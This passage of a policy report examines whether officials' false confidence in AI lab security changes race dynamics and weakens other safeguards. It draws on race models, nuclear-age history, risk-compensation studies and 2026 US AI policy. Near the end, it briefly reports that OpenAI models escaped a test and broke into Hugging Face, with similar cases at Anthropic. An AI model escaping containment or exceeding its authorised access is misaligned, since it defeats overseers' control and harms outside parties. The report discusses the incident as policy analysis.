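A theft matters less over time. A rival six months behind would have reached the stolen model's level within six months anyway, so after that the copy helps little unless it has sped up the rival's research or the rival has stolen a newer model. A rival 17 months behind could benefit for 17 months. With a longer lead, an undetected theft therefore makes the estimate wrong by more months and can keep it wrong for longer.

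## Whether a larger perceived lead speeds or slows a race

A government that overrates its lead could speed up, hoping to make that lead decisive, as the last step of the false-confidence chain predicts. Or it could show slack, moving more slowly or watching its rival less closely because it feels safely ahead. Slack can be deliberate caution or neglect. Mathematical models of technology races mostly predict slack, with some important exceptions, but the history of the early nuclear age is less clear-cut.

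### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that several later papers build on. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team receives 1 if its own AI works safely, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster. The enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where they don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

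If all the teams know each other's capabilities, a leader that believes it is further ahead takes more care. It chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. At that level, the second team would have to take too much risk to make overtaking worthwhile. With e at 0.5, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.2, and one that is 0.3 ahead chooses 0.6.

The same is true of teams that know only their own capability. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), which for two teams with e at 1 is half its capability. Strong teams can take more precautions because they expect to win anyway, while weak teams take more risks.

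In many cases, however, more knowledge makes the race more dangerous overall. For two teams with e at 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, the paper's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33 per cent if each knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each knows both. With full information, the danger arises when teams discover they are almost level.

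Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a leader that is wrong about the size of its lead, but their model can be extended to include one. Suppose a theft cut the leader's lead from 0.3 to 0.1, leaving the leader with a capability of 1.1 and the rival with 1, and that e is 0.5. The rival knows about the theft and can predict how much safety the leader will choose.

| | Leader knows about the theft | Leader doesn't know |
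|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety level | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Winner | Leader | Rival |
| Winner's safety level | 0.2 | Just under 0.5 |
| Chance of disaster | 80% | About 50% |
| Leader's average payoff | 0.2 | About 0.25 |

The unsuspecting leader scores only 0.5 (1.1 − 0.6), so the rival can win while taking considerable precautions. The leader loses the race because of its false confidence, but a disaster becomes less likely. The leader even ends up slightly better off, because at this level of enmity it still values a rival's success half as much as its own. With e at 1, a disaster again becomes less likely, but the leader's payoff falls from 0.1 to 0. An undetected theft therefore does the most harm to a government that considers defeat as bad as catastrophe.

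### How much luck matters

In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two countries have performance k₁ and k₂ (capability minus safety, as before), the first wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m is the decisiveness of the race. When m is high, a small advantage nearly settles the result. This happens when everyone knows what needs to be done, for instance because the new technology is a version of an existing one. Decisiveness is low when success in research depends largely on luck.

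The table applies the formula to a leader that gives up 0.1 of its performance for extra safety while its rival changes nothing. Each cell shows the leader's chance of winning before and after this trade.

| | Small lead (0.2) | Large lead (0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Luck matters a lot (m = 2) | 60% → 55% | 77% → 73% |
| Luck matters little (m = 20) | 98% → 88% | Over 99.9% → over 99.9% |

If luck matters a lot, caution reduces the leader's chance of winning by about the same amount whatever the size of its lead, so overestimating the lead changes little. If luck matters little, caution barely reduces that chance for a country far ahead but reduces it a lot for one just in front. A government that believed its lead was 0.6 when it was really 0.2 would expect the extra safety to have no effect on its chance of winning, when it would lower that chance by 10 percentage points.

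Emery-Xu and colleagues find that risk usually rises with decisiveness, and that revealing capabilities has two opposite effects. Countries compete less if they learn they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn they are close. In the example they plot, the second effect outweighs the first only when decisiveness (m) is above about 6. Below that, revealing capabilities makes the race safer.

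### When leaders race from in front

A leader that thinks the technology is fairly safe may keep racing however far ahead it is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading company's models get ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

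In one of their examples, a company's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the companies' top speed. The outcome depends on the average danger of racing, which they call the effective hazard. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the companies can't sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above 1, constant racing by both is not stable. Between these values, either a permanent slowdown or constant racing is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other.

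At a hazard of 0.9, a leader slightly in front can slow down and let its rival draw level. If the rival then slows down too, both stay safe, but if it keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5 per cent less than if it had raced throughout. That small loss is enough to make a leader race from the start if it expects no cooperation. A company can't tell from the size of its lead whether its rival will cooperate.

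Fudenberg and Koh also find that a leader keeps racing if its models are already far beyond what safety research can handle, because waiting for safety to catch up would cost too much. A lead over the rival therefore encourages caution only if safety research is close enough behind. The longer a company can keep a new model secret, the further it can get ahead before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to break an understanding to hold back. A secretly stolen model might have a similar effect between governments. Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profits, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

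The rival's position matters as well. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard that is close enough to catch up will cut corners, and the leader may take more risks in response. A leader that overestimates its lead will probably assume its rival is too far behind to take risks, and so relax when the rival is most likely to cut corners.

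Certainty about the technology can lead a country that is ahead to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two countries that choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Countries that are nearly level usually race. A country well ahead may pause if it fears catastrophe enough, even while its rival races to catch up. But if it is confident about what building superintelligence will take and has little fear of losing control, it may race because it is sure of winning.

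The development of the first atomic bomb illustrates the effect of certainty. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the country then greatly increased its spending, and by 1944 the project had cost 0.4 per cent of its GDP.

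Believing that a rival is far behind can thus have the opposite effect from believing that superintelligence is close. Trust in lab security supports only the first belief, because an official who thinks that nobody can steal the country's models has no new reason to think that superintelligence is close. Overrating the lead would probably speed up a race only if officials held both beliefs.

### Experiments and games

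Some evidence suggests that people become more careful when they are ahead. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely and move one and a half. The unsafe choice also had a larger immediate payoff, but it raised the player's chance of a setback after winning or drawing. Races lasted at least five rounds, with a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

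The researchers had predicted that players would take fewer risks when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. An exploratory analysis suggested that if both players had chosen safely in the previous round, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices.

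By contrast, the estimates imply that a bigger lead made players slightly more likely to take a risk if they had just taken one and their opponent had played safely. A lead may therefore make a careful player more careful without restraining one who is already racing. The opponent's behaviour had a stronger effect than the lead. An unsafe choice by one player raised the odds that the other would make one in the next round by roughly 80 per cent. The players weren't officials, and the experiment didn't mislead anyone about who was ahead.

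The role-playing games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* give less reason to expect caution from a leader. In 43 games between 2020 and 2024, participants played the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitators offered this choice in almost every game. Many of the participants worked on AI or its governance, or were training to.

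This may partly reflect how close the races were. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI in the same final turn, so few leaders had time to spare. In quite a few games the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, which gives even a leader that is well ahead a reason to hurry. There were also signs of slack, as governments that had acted firmly on safety early in a game sometimes turned to other goals later.

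When a theft in the last turn suddenly changed the race, some teams launched further attacks, others abruptly began negotiating, and in some games nobody responded.

The evidence from these games has serious weaknesses. The three facilitators identified the patterns largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. The paper doesn't report how large a lead the teams thought they had, so it can't show whether overrating a lead changed their behaviour.

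### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its analysts overestimated how long this would last. The dates in the table come from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951, and doubtful before 1953 |
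| July 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, five days after the last of these forecasts and about 46 months before the date analysts thought most probable. President Truman had received the same dates in the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), which described mid-1950 as the earliest "remotely possible" date. The agency expected the Soviet Union to have no more than 20 bombs in 1955 if it built the first in 1953, or 50 if it built the first in 1950.

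The analysts based these forecasts less on trust in American secrecy than on uranium ore, industrial capacity and how long each stage had taken the United States. They used these indirect measures because Soviet secrecy left them with little direct evidence. American high-grade ore was at least 50 per cent uranium, while Soviet ore was often only 1 or 2 per cent. The United States and Britain had also bought up foreign supplies and restricted exports of equipment. The analysts concluded that the ore shortage would cancel out whatever the Soviet Union had gained from spying or from captured German scientists.

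They stuck to this view despite good evidence against it. In January 1947 a source at a German chemical plant reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the United States produced 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except making uranium metal, and this amount was enough for up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have enough ore for a programme that size, but it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

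Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two. That would account for between a quarter and a half of the 46-month error, with the rest coming from mistakes about Soviet ore and industry. The episode is therefore a poor example of false confidence in security, though it is a good one of an overrated lead. A closer parallel today would be an official who accepts that China might steal a model but assumes that a chip shortage would make the theft harmless.

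During its nuclear monopoly, the United States only partly acted as though its lead allowed it to slow down. Declassified government figures put the stockpile at 9 weapons in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. The slow start is consistent with a sense of safety, but the country was also demobilising after a world war and its reactors had technical problems. The stockpile then almost quadrupled within a year, while the CIA still thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. Growing tension over Berlin could explain this increase better than either confidence or fear of a Soviet bomb.

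A State Department note on the July 1949 estimate contains a more direct sign of caution. The United States had been extracting plutonium at about half the rate that the analysts assumed for the Soviet Union. After recalculating the risks, it was just moving to the higher rate by leaving uranium in its reactors for longer. The note predicted that the Soviet Union would be more willing to take the extra risk because it was short of uranium. This is much as the models predict, with a careful leader and a laggard that cuts corners. But the United States gave up its caution shortly before the Soviet test, so the test can't have been the reason.

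The United States was most clearly lax in monitoring its rival. According to Steury, the CIA's estimates office produced about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, and none was devoted to the Soviet atomic programme. The office was busy with the Berlin blockade and a possible communist victory in Italy. But the National Security Archive notes that Lewis Strauss, one of the commissioners in charge of atomic energy, pressed for a system to detect foreign tests because he feared an "atomic Pearl Harbor".

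The United States sped up soon after the Soviet test. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to proceed, and that spring a strategy review he had requested called for far higher military spending. The Soviet leaders had apparently expected such a reaction. Burr, in *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*, says that they wanted to keep the test secret so as not to give the United States a reason to speed up. But the Korean War began in June 1950, so the test explains the hydrogen bomb decision better than it explains the large rise in spending that came later.

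### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the United States made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet Union's missile force. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 such missiles to the Soviet Union's 4.

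Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States began a risky build-up because it believed it was behind. Khrushchev had hoped that boasting would make the United States give up. But because he didn't reveal what the Soviet Union had, the United States couldn't tell how large the gap was, and it hurried. The researchers think a credible disclosure of Soviet capabilities might have prevented the race.

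This supports the idea that governments speed up when they think they have lost a lead. But the United States didn't slow down after officials learned that they were actually ahead by ten to one. Most of the build-up came after that discovery, and by 1965 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles, at least 25 times as many as in 1961.

Officials may have been carrying out plans they had made when they were afraid, with factories and military units already committed. President Kennedy had also campaigned on the missile gap, which made it harder to cut the programme. Or they may have wanted to make a comfortable lead overwhelming, which would be a real case of confidence speeding up a race. The missile totals fit all these explanations.

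The space race is a simpler example of a country moving slowly until a rival's success surprised it. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme, and President Eisenhower gave low priority to launching an American satellite quickly. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik that month, he made speed a priority, and the first American satellite went up within four months. Sputnik was public and genuine evidence of Soviet progress, unlike Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

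### Slack, shock and momentum

The atomic monopoly fits the view that officials relax when they are confident in their lead, and speed up after the shock of losing it, better than the view that confidence speeds the race. The missile gap supports only the part about the shock. In neither case did officials clearly speed up because they overrated their lead. These cases suggest that false confidence in AI lab security would more often lead to complacency than to a faster race, followed by a rush if officials discovered a theft.

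The rush could be dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found falling behind a rival unacceptable. Sacks saw complacency in American companies before DeepSeek's R1, which may be a milder version of the pattern, though it involved companies rather than officials and no theft of weights.

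Races also seem easier to start out of fear than to stop once the fear has passed. The United States kept building missiles after the missile gap turned out to be imaginary. The Manhattan Project, which began partly from fear of a German bomb, continued to take unnecessary risks after Germany was clearly going to lose the war. If AI policy works the same way, officials who overrate their lead when a race is already under way may not slow down at all, and may fail to notice when hurrying stops being useful. The experiment hinted at something similar, since a lead calmed only the players who had just played safely.

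Two cases, the atomic monopoly and the missile gap, can't settle the question. Both involve the same two countries and closely related weapons, and both are famous because the United States was badly surprised. A government that overrated its lead for years without being surprised would be much harder to find in the historical record. Only the atomic monopoly involves an overrated lead, so using the missile gap as evidence requires assuming that overrating a lead has the opposite effect to underrating one. Berlin, Korea and an election also pushed American policy in the direction that gaining or losing a lead is supposed to have pushed it.

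The government also ran the atomic programme itself, so officials could slow the work directly if they relaxed. Commercial AI development might continue at the same speed while relaxed officials paid less attention to security, oversight and their rival's progress.

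## Whether trust in security weakens other safeguards

Officials who trust lab security might relax other safeguards even if they don't want to race. They could decide that well-guarded models need less testing, or that it is safe to sell China better chips. This would be risk compensation, taking more risk because a safeguard makes people feel protected. Researchers have found signs of it among drivers and in towns behind flood defences, but experiments with voters have more often found no effect or the reverse. No American official appears to have publicly cited strong lab security as a reason to relax or omit another AI safeguard.

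### Compensation, moral hazard and substitution

A driver who goes faster after buying a car with better brakes is compensating for the improved safety. The driver saves time and bears much of the added risk. Moral hazard occurs when people take more risk because someone else will bear the loss, as when a driver leaves an insured car unlocked. An AI company's behavior is closer to moral hazard if it spends too little on security because a theft would hurt the country more than it would hurt sales.

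Dropping a safeguard can also be sensible when a new one makes it unnecessary. A hospital that switches to disposable needles, for example, can stop sterilising needles for reuse. Lab security can't replace testing in this way, because it stops outsiders from copying a model but doesn't stop customers from misusing it or the model from doing things its developer never intended. Lab security could partly replace limits on chip exports, since one benefit of those limits is that they leave a thief with fewer chips to run a stolen model. But export limits also slow China's own AI development, which lab security doesn't do.

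A safeguard can leave people safer even if they respond by taking more risks. Suppose it halves the harm from each risky act and people take 30 per cent more risks. Total harm falls to 65 per cent of its old level (0.5 × 1.3), and people would have to take twice as many risks to cancel the benefit. If the safeguard doesn't work but people believe it does, the same response raises harm by 30 per cent. Officials with false confidence in lab security would be in this position. Seat belts and levees do give some protection, so research on them is better evidence of how people respond than of how much harm the response would do when the safeguard doesn't work.

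### Drivers in safer cars

The best-known evidence is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 study of American rules that required safer cars. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, explains that Peltzman compared trends in road deaths with economic and other trends. Peltzman concluded that extra deaths among people outside the car had offset the benefit to those inside. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975), a version for policymakers, concluded more cautiously that the evidence was broadly consistent with some increase in risk-taking.

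Forty professors of law and economics discussed the study at a conference that year and objected only to the general limits of the statistical method, according to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976). Robertson was more critical, citing other studies in which seat belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among occupants. Those studies don't settle the matter, because the extra deaths in Peltzman's account were among pedestrians and motorcyclists.

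Crandall and Graham's *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (1984) also used data over time. It found some compensation, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Later research fits this milder version. Econlib quotes a summary of studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. The studies also found that a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious injuries to NASCAR drivers, while accidents per race increased.

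Drivers differ from officials in relevant ways. A driver feels the brakes every day and decides alone how fast to go, while an official might hear about lab security a few times a year, rarely learns whether it has failed, and shares decisions with many others.

### Towns behind levees

Building behind flood levees is a closer comparison because governments build the levees and usually control what people may build behind them. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared changes in house-building in areas that gained a levee with changes in areas that had none. New levees raised the rate of residential building by more than 50 per cent, and the effect faded but lasted for decades.

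Springer Nature Communities' *Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* is the researchers' account of another study, which matched thousands of levees with about 70 years of American land-use records. After a levee went up, towns spread faster on the land behind it than in the surrounding county, especially in the central and western United States. In some counties, however, growth slowed afterwards. The researchers think laws and regulations may gradually have reversed the overall effect, which suggests that rules can prevent compensation even if people still feel safe.

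More building behind a levee doesn't always mean that anyone was falsely confident. Nicholas Pinter, who studies floods at the University of California, Davis, told CapRadio (2016) that one levee in Sacramento "was built for the purpose of encouraging construction", with the profits going to developers. The wish to build came before the levee in that case. If the developers sold the houses and left others to bear the flood risk, this was also closer to moral hazard than to risk compensation. Similarly, a government might praise lab security to justify a decision to speed up AI development that it had already made for other reasons.

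### Voters and solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Critics have long worried that people who hear about it will lose interest in cutting emissions. Researchers can test this by telling a random half of a sample about the technology and then asking everyone about climate policy.

In *Does solar geoengineering crowd out climate change mitigation efforts?*, Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) did this with 1,571 American adults in June 2020. The respondents then voted on an imaginary carbon tax that would cost the average person about $10 a month. A short questionnaire sorted them by their views on social hierarchy and individual freedom.

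| Respondents | Support for the tax without the information | Support with the information |
|---|---|---|
| All | 65.5% | 68.7% |
| Egalitarian | 79.8% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchical | 45.6% | 45.7% |
| Communitarian | 79.4% | 85.6% |
| Individualistic | 47.0% | 46.7% |

Reading about geoengineering did not lower support for the tax by more than a fraction of a point in any group, and it raised support among people who already tended to favour the tax. The overall difference of 3.2 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.172). After the researchers adjusted for other differences between respondents, the difference was 3.5 points and statistically significant (p = 0.040). But the adjustment included opinions of the tax that respondents gave after reading about geoengineering, and the reading may have changed those opinions, so the adjusted figure is less reliable than it looks.

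*Geoengineering, moral hazard, and trust in climate science* (Fairbrother, 2016) reports a similar experiment on a representative British sample. A brief introduction to geoengineering made no difference to most people's willingness to pay taxes on polluting energy. In British focus groups, several participants said they would do more to cut their own emissions if they saw government and industry investing in geoengineering. *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument* describes this as a possible "galvanizing" effect. The exception is a 2019 study cited by Cherry and colleagues, in which support for cutting emissions fell when the researchers presented geoengineering as a major solution to climate change.

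These studies suggest that people are most likely to respond to a safeguard by taking more risk if they gain directly from the extra risk, as drivers and property developers do, and if they think the safeguard solves most of the problem. They may become more careful if hearing about the safeguard makes the danger seem more real. By analogy, officials might relax if they hear that the labs have solved security, but might ask for more testing as well if they hear that the labs are struggling to stop Chinese spies.

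### Chip sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful chip but not its best, to approved customers in China. The Commerce Department had presumed it would refuse such sales, but in January it began judging each application separately under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Sellers have to show that American customers won't face delays, and shipments to China can't exceed half of those to American customers. The rule also requires the Chinese buyer to have security procedures that keep unauthorised users off the chips, but these procedures don't affect how well American labs protect their models.

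Officials gave several reasons for the change:

- Trump said that it would support American jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, said that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)).
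- David Sacks backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in its home market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).
- Other officials saw the H200 as a compromise between selling China the best chips and selling it none, which they thought would help Huawei (ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*).

A person familiar with the discussions also told Bloomberg that Trump thought the security risk was lower because Huawei already offered comparable systems (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025). This argument that the H200 sales add little danger depends on Huawei's strength, not on the security of American labs. It is also incomplete, because Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

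By 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). That is nearly eight times as many as Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger data centre. Sales on this scale would make a stolen model much more useful to China, so an official who expected theft would have had good reason to object. None of the stated reasons deals with this. But approval doesn't mean a sale took place, and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

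Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came closest to risk-compensation reasoning. That month the administration moved to stop Chinese companies from using the latest chips remotely, under a rule that gives the commerce secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). Days later Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, because proper ones were in place and "the remote access has been curtailed". He was citing one safeguard as a reason not to add another, but that safeguard was a limit on chips, not lab security. It is also a poor substitute for restrictions on older chips, because blocking remote access to the newest chips doesn't limit what a Chinese company can do with older ones it owns.

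### The June order on testing before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs agencies to identify models with advanced hacking abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for them. Under the scheme, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval.

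An earlier draft of Trump's AI executive order would have required 90 days of testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but White House officials disagreed about how strictly to regulate. Industry representatives had argued that a longer period would slow releases (EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, 2026). Trump wrote in the order that the country leads because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also made it American policy to protect intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and did not suggest that companies had already solved the problem.

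The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme may miss models if major developers decline to take part. It also describes a broader shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models act on human values, to protecting AI from threats such as cyberattacks. This shift could weaken safety rules even if officials have no false confidence in lab security. Officials have limited time, and those who think lab security is poor may spend more of it on keeping spies out and less on how models behave.

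The scheme that followed in August applies only to closed models. It explicitly leaves released open models unrestricted, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Lab security can't explain the exemption for open models, because anyone can already download their weights. One outside expert thought the administration feared a few companies dominating closed AI more than it feared Chinese competition.

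### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

Ten days after the order, the administration took a much harder line with Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide.

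Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The company and the administration had already fallen out over military uses of AI, so the decision may not have been purely technical. Kessler later told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). He added that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

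Two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, after finding that appropriate safeguards were in place against "diversion risks" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, again citing an evaluation of those risks (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

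This case comes closest to showing trust in security weakening another safeguard, because an official relaxed a control after deciding that a company's safeguards were good enough. But nobody has said publicly what those safeguards were or whether they protected the weights. The original concern was that the wrong people would use the models, which they could do without stealing the weights. If Anthropic had fixed that problem, its safeguards replaced the control. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards for future releases, so the episode may have left the company under more oversight than before.

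### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Notable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
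| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval before release | Government would not test models directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations | No binding federal safety standards |

No sponsor appears to have explained these gaps by saying that lab security is strong. The bills would add safeguards, and the reasons lawmakers gave for stricter rules in 2026 were mostly about models causing harm or acting on their own. Rep. Ted Lieu said his July bill, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown in certain emergencies, was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm" (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). After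 OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam wanted the FRONTIER Act to include rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

The White House had opposed most regulation, but Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

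### Lawmakers who want security and testing

Some lawmakers want both better protection from foreign adversaries and stricter oversight of models. In August, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, and four colleagues called for action against misuse by adversaries and against models that don't behave as intended. They wanted Congress to pass a law on how the government evaluates frontier models (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Adam Schiff, one of the four colleagues, later introduced the MONITOR Act.

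Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, formed a caucus on AI safety in November. They cited the Hugging Face breach and similar cases at Anthropic, as well as threats to national security (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser, told Congress that counterintelligence had to cover private companies. He also wanted much tougher enforcement against chip smuggling, Defense One reported.

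Concern about copying doesn't always lead to calls for testing. A bipartisan bill in October called for federal guidance on countering distillation (CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). One sponsor argued that staying ahead is extremely expensive for American companies and that distillation rewards stealing over innovation.

Risk compensation could explain why some lawmakers ask for both stronger lab security and other safeguards. If trust in lab security makes officials relax, doubt about it should make them want more safeguards. But lawmakers who worry about AI in general might ask for both even without risk compensation.

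Suppose that 80 of 100 worried officials doubt lab security, but only 20 of 100 unworried ones do. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the worried group and 30 per cent of the unworried group want compulsory testing, whether or not they doubt lab security. General worry alone then produces a 30-point gap in support for testing, with 70 per cent of doubters in favour, against 40 per cent of those who trust the labs.

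The White House worried about theft but kept testing voluntary, which is better evidence against the idea that officials compensate for weak security with stricter testing. However, that worry may have been mainly about distillation. Statements from officials who are confident in lab security but want strict testing would also be useful, but no such official has spoken publicly.

An official who wanted to loosen a rule would probably mention strong lab security if it seemed a convincing argument, so the lack of such statements is some evidence against deliberate compensation. It is weaker evidence against unconscious compensation. Compensation may also come later, just as people build behind a levee after it is finished. Most frontier labs are not yet secure enough to justify telling officials that they can stop attacks by hostile states.

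### How to test officials directly

An experiment like the one on geoengineering could separate trust in lab security from general worry. Researchers would randomly assign congressional and agency staff to one of four briefings of equal length, then ask them about policy.

| Briefing | Content |
|---|---|
| A | An unrelated fact sheet about the AI industry |
| B | The danger of weight theft, with no judgement of lab security |
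| C | The same danger, with an expert's view that leading labs could stop most state attacks |
| D | The same danger, with an expert's view that they could not |

Comparing groups A and B would show how attention to theft affects support for other safeguards. If it has a galvanising effect, support would be higher in group B. Groups C and D would both have read about the same danger, so comparing them would show the effect of trust. Risk compensation predicts lower support in group C.

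To cover each step of the false-confidence chain, researchers would first ask officials how likely a theft is within a year, which would check that the briefings had changed their beliefs, and how many months the United States is ahead. They would then ask whether officials support compulsory testing, tighter chip controls, faster permits and spending on plans for a theft. A drop in support for testing would be the clearest sign that trust in security weakens other safeguards, because securing a model's weights doesn't replace testing it, but lower support for chip controls could be partly sensible.

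Researchers wouldn't need to give officials false information about national security, which would be unethical. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed widely about what would stop a top-priority state operation, so researchers could give each group of officials a different set of these opinions and explain the disagreement afterwards.

Finding enough participants would be harder. Each group would need about 385 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in support. Even if all 535 members of Congress took part, groups of about 134 could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. Staff would have to make up most of the sample, and their answers might not match those of the people they work for.

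Survey answers also commit respondents to nothing. *Moral hazards and solar radiation management* describes an experiment with 2,284 Americans that addressed this by recording donations to climate charities and clicks on petitions as well as opinions. A similar experiment with officials could offer them a real briefing on how to respond to a theft and record who accepted.

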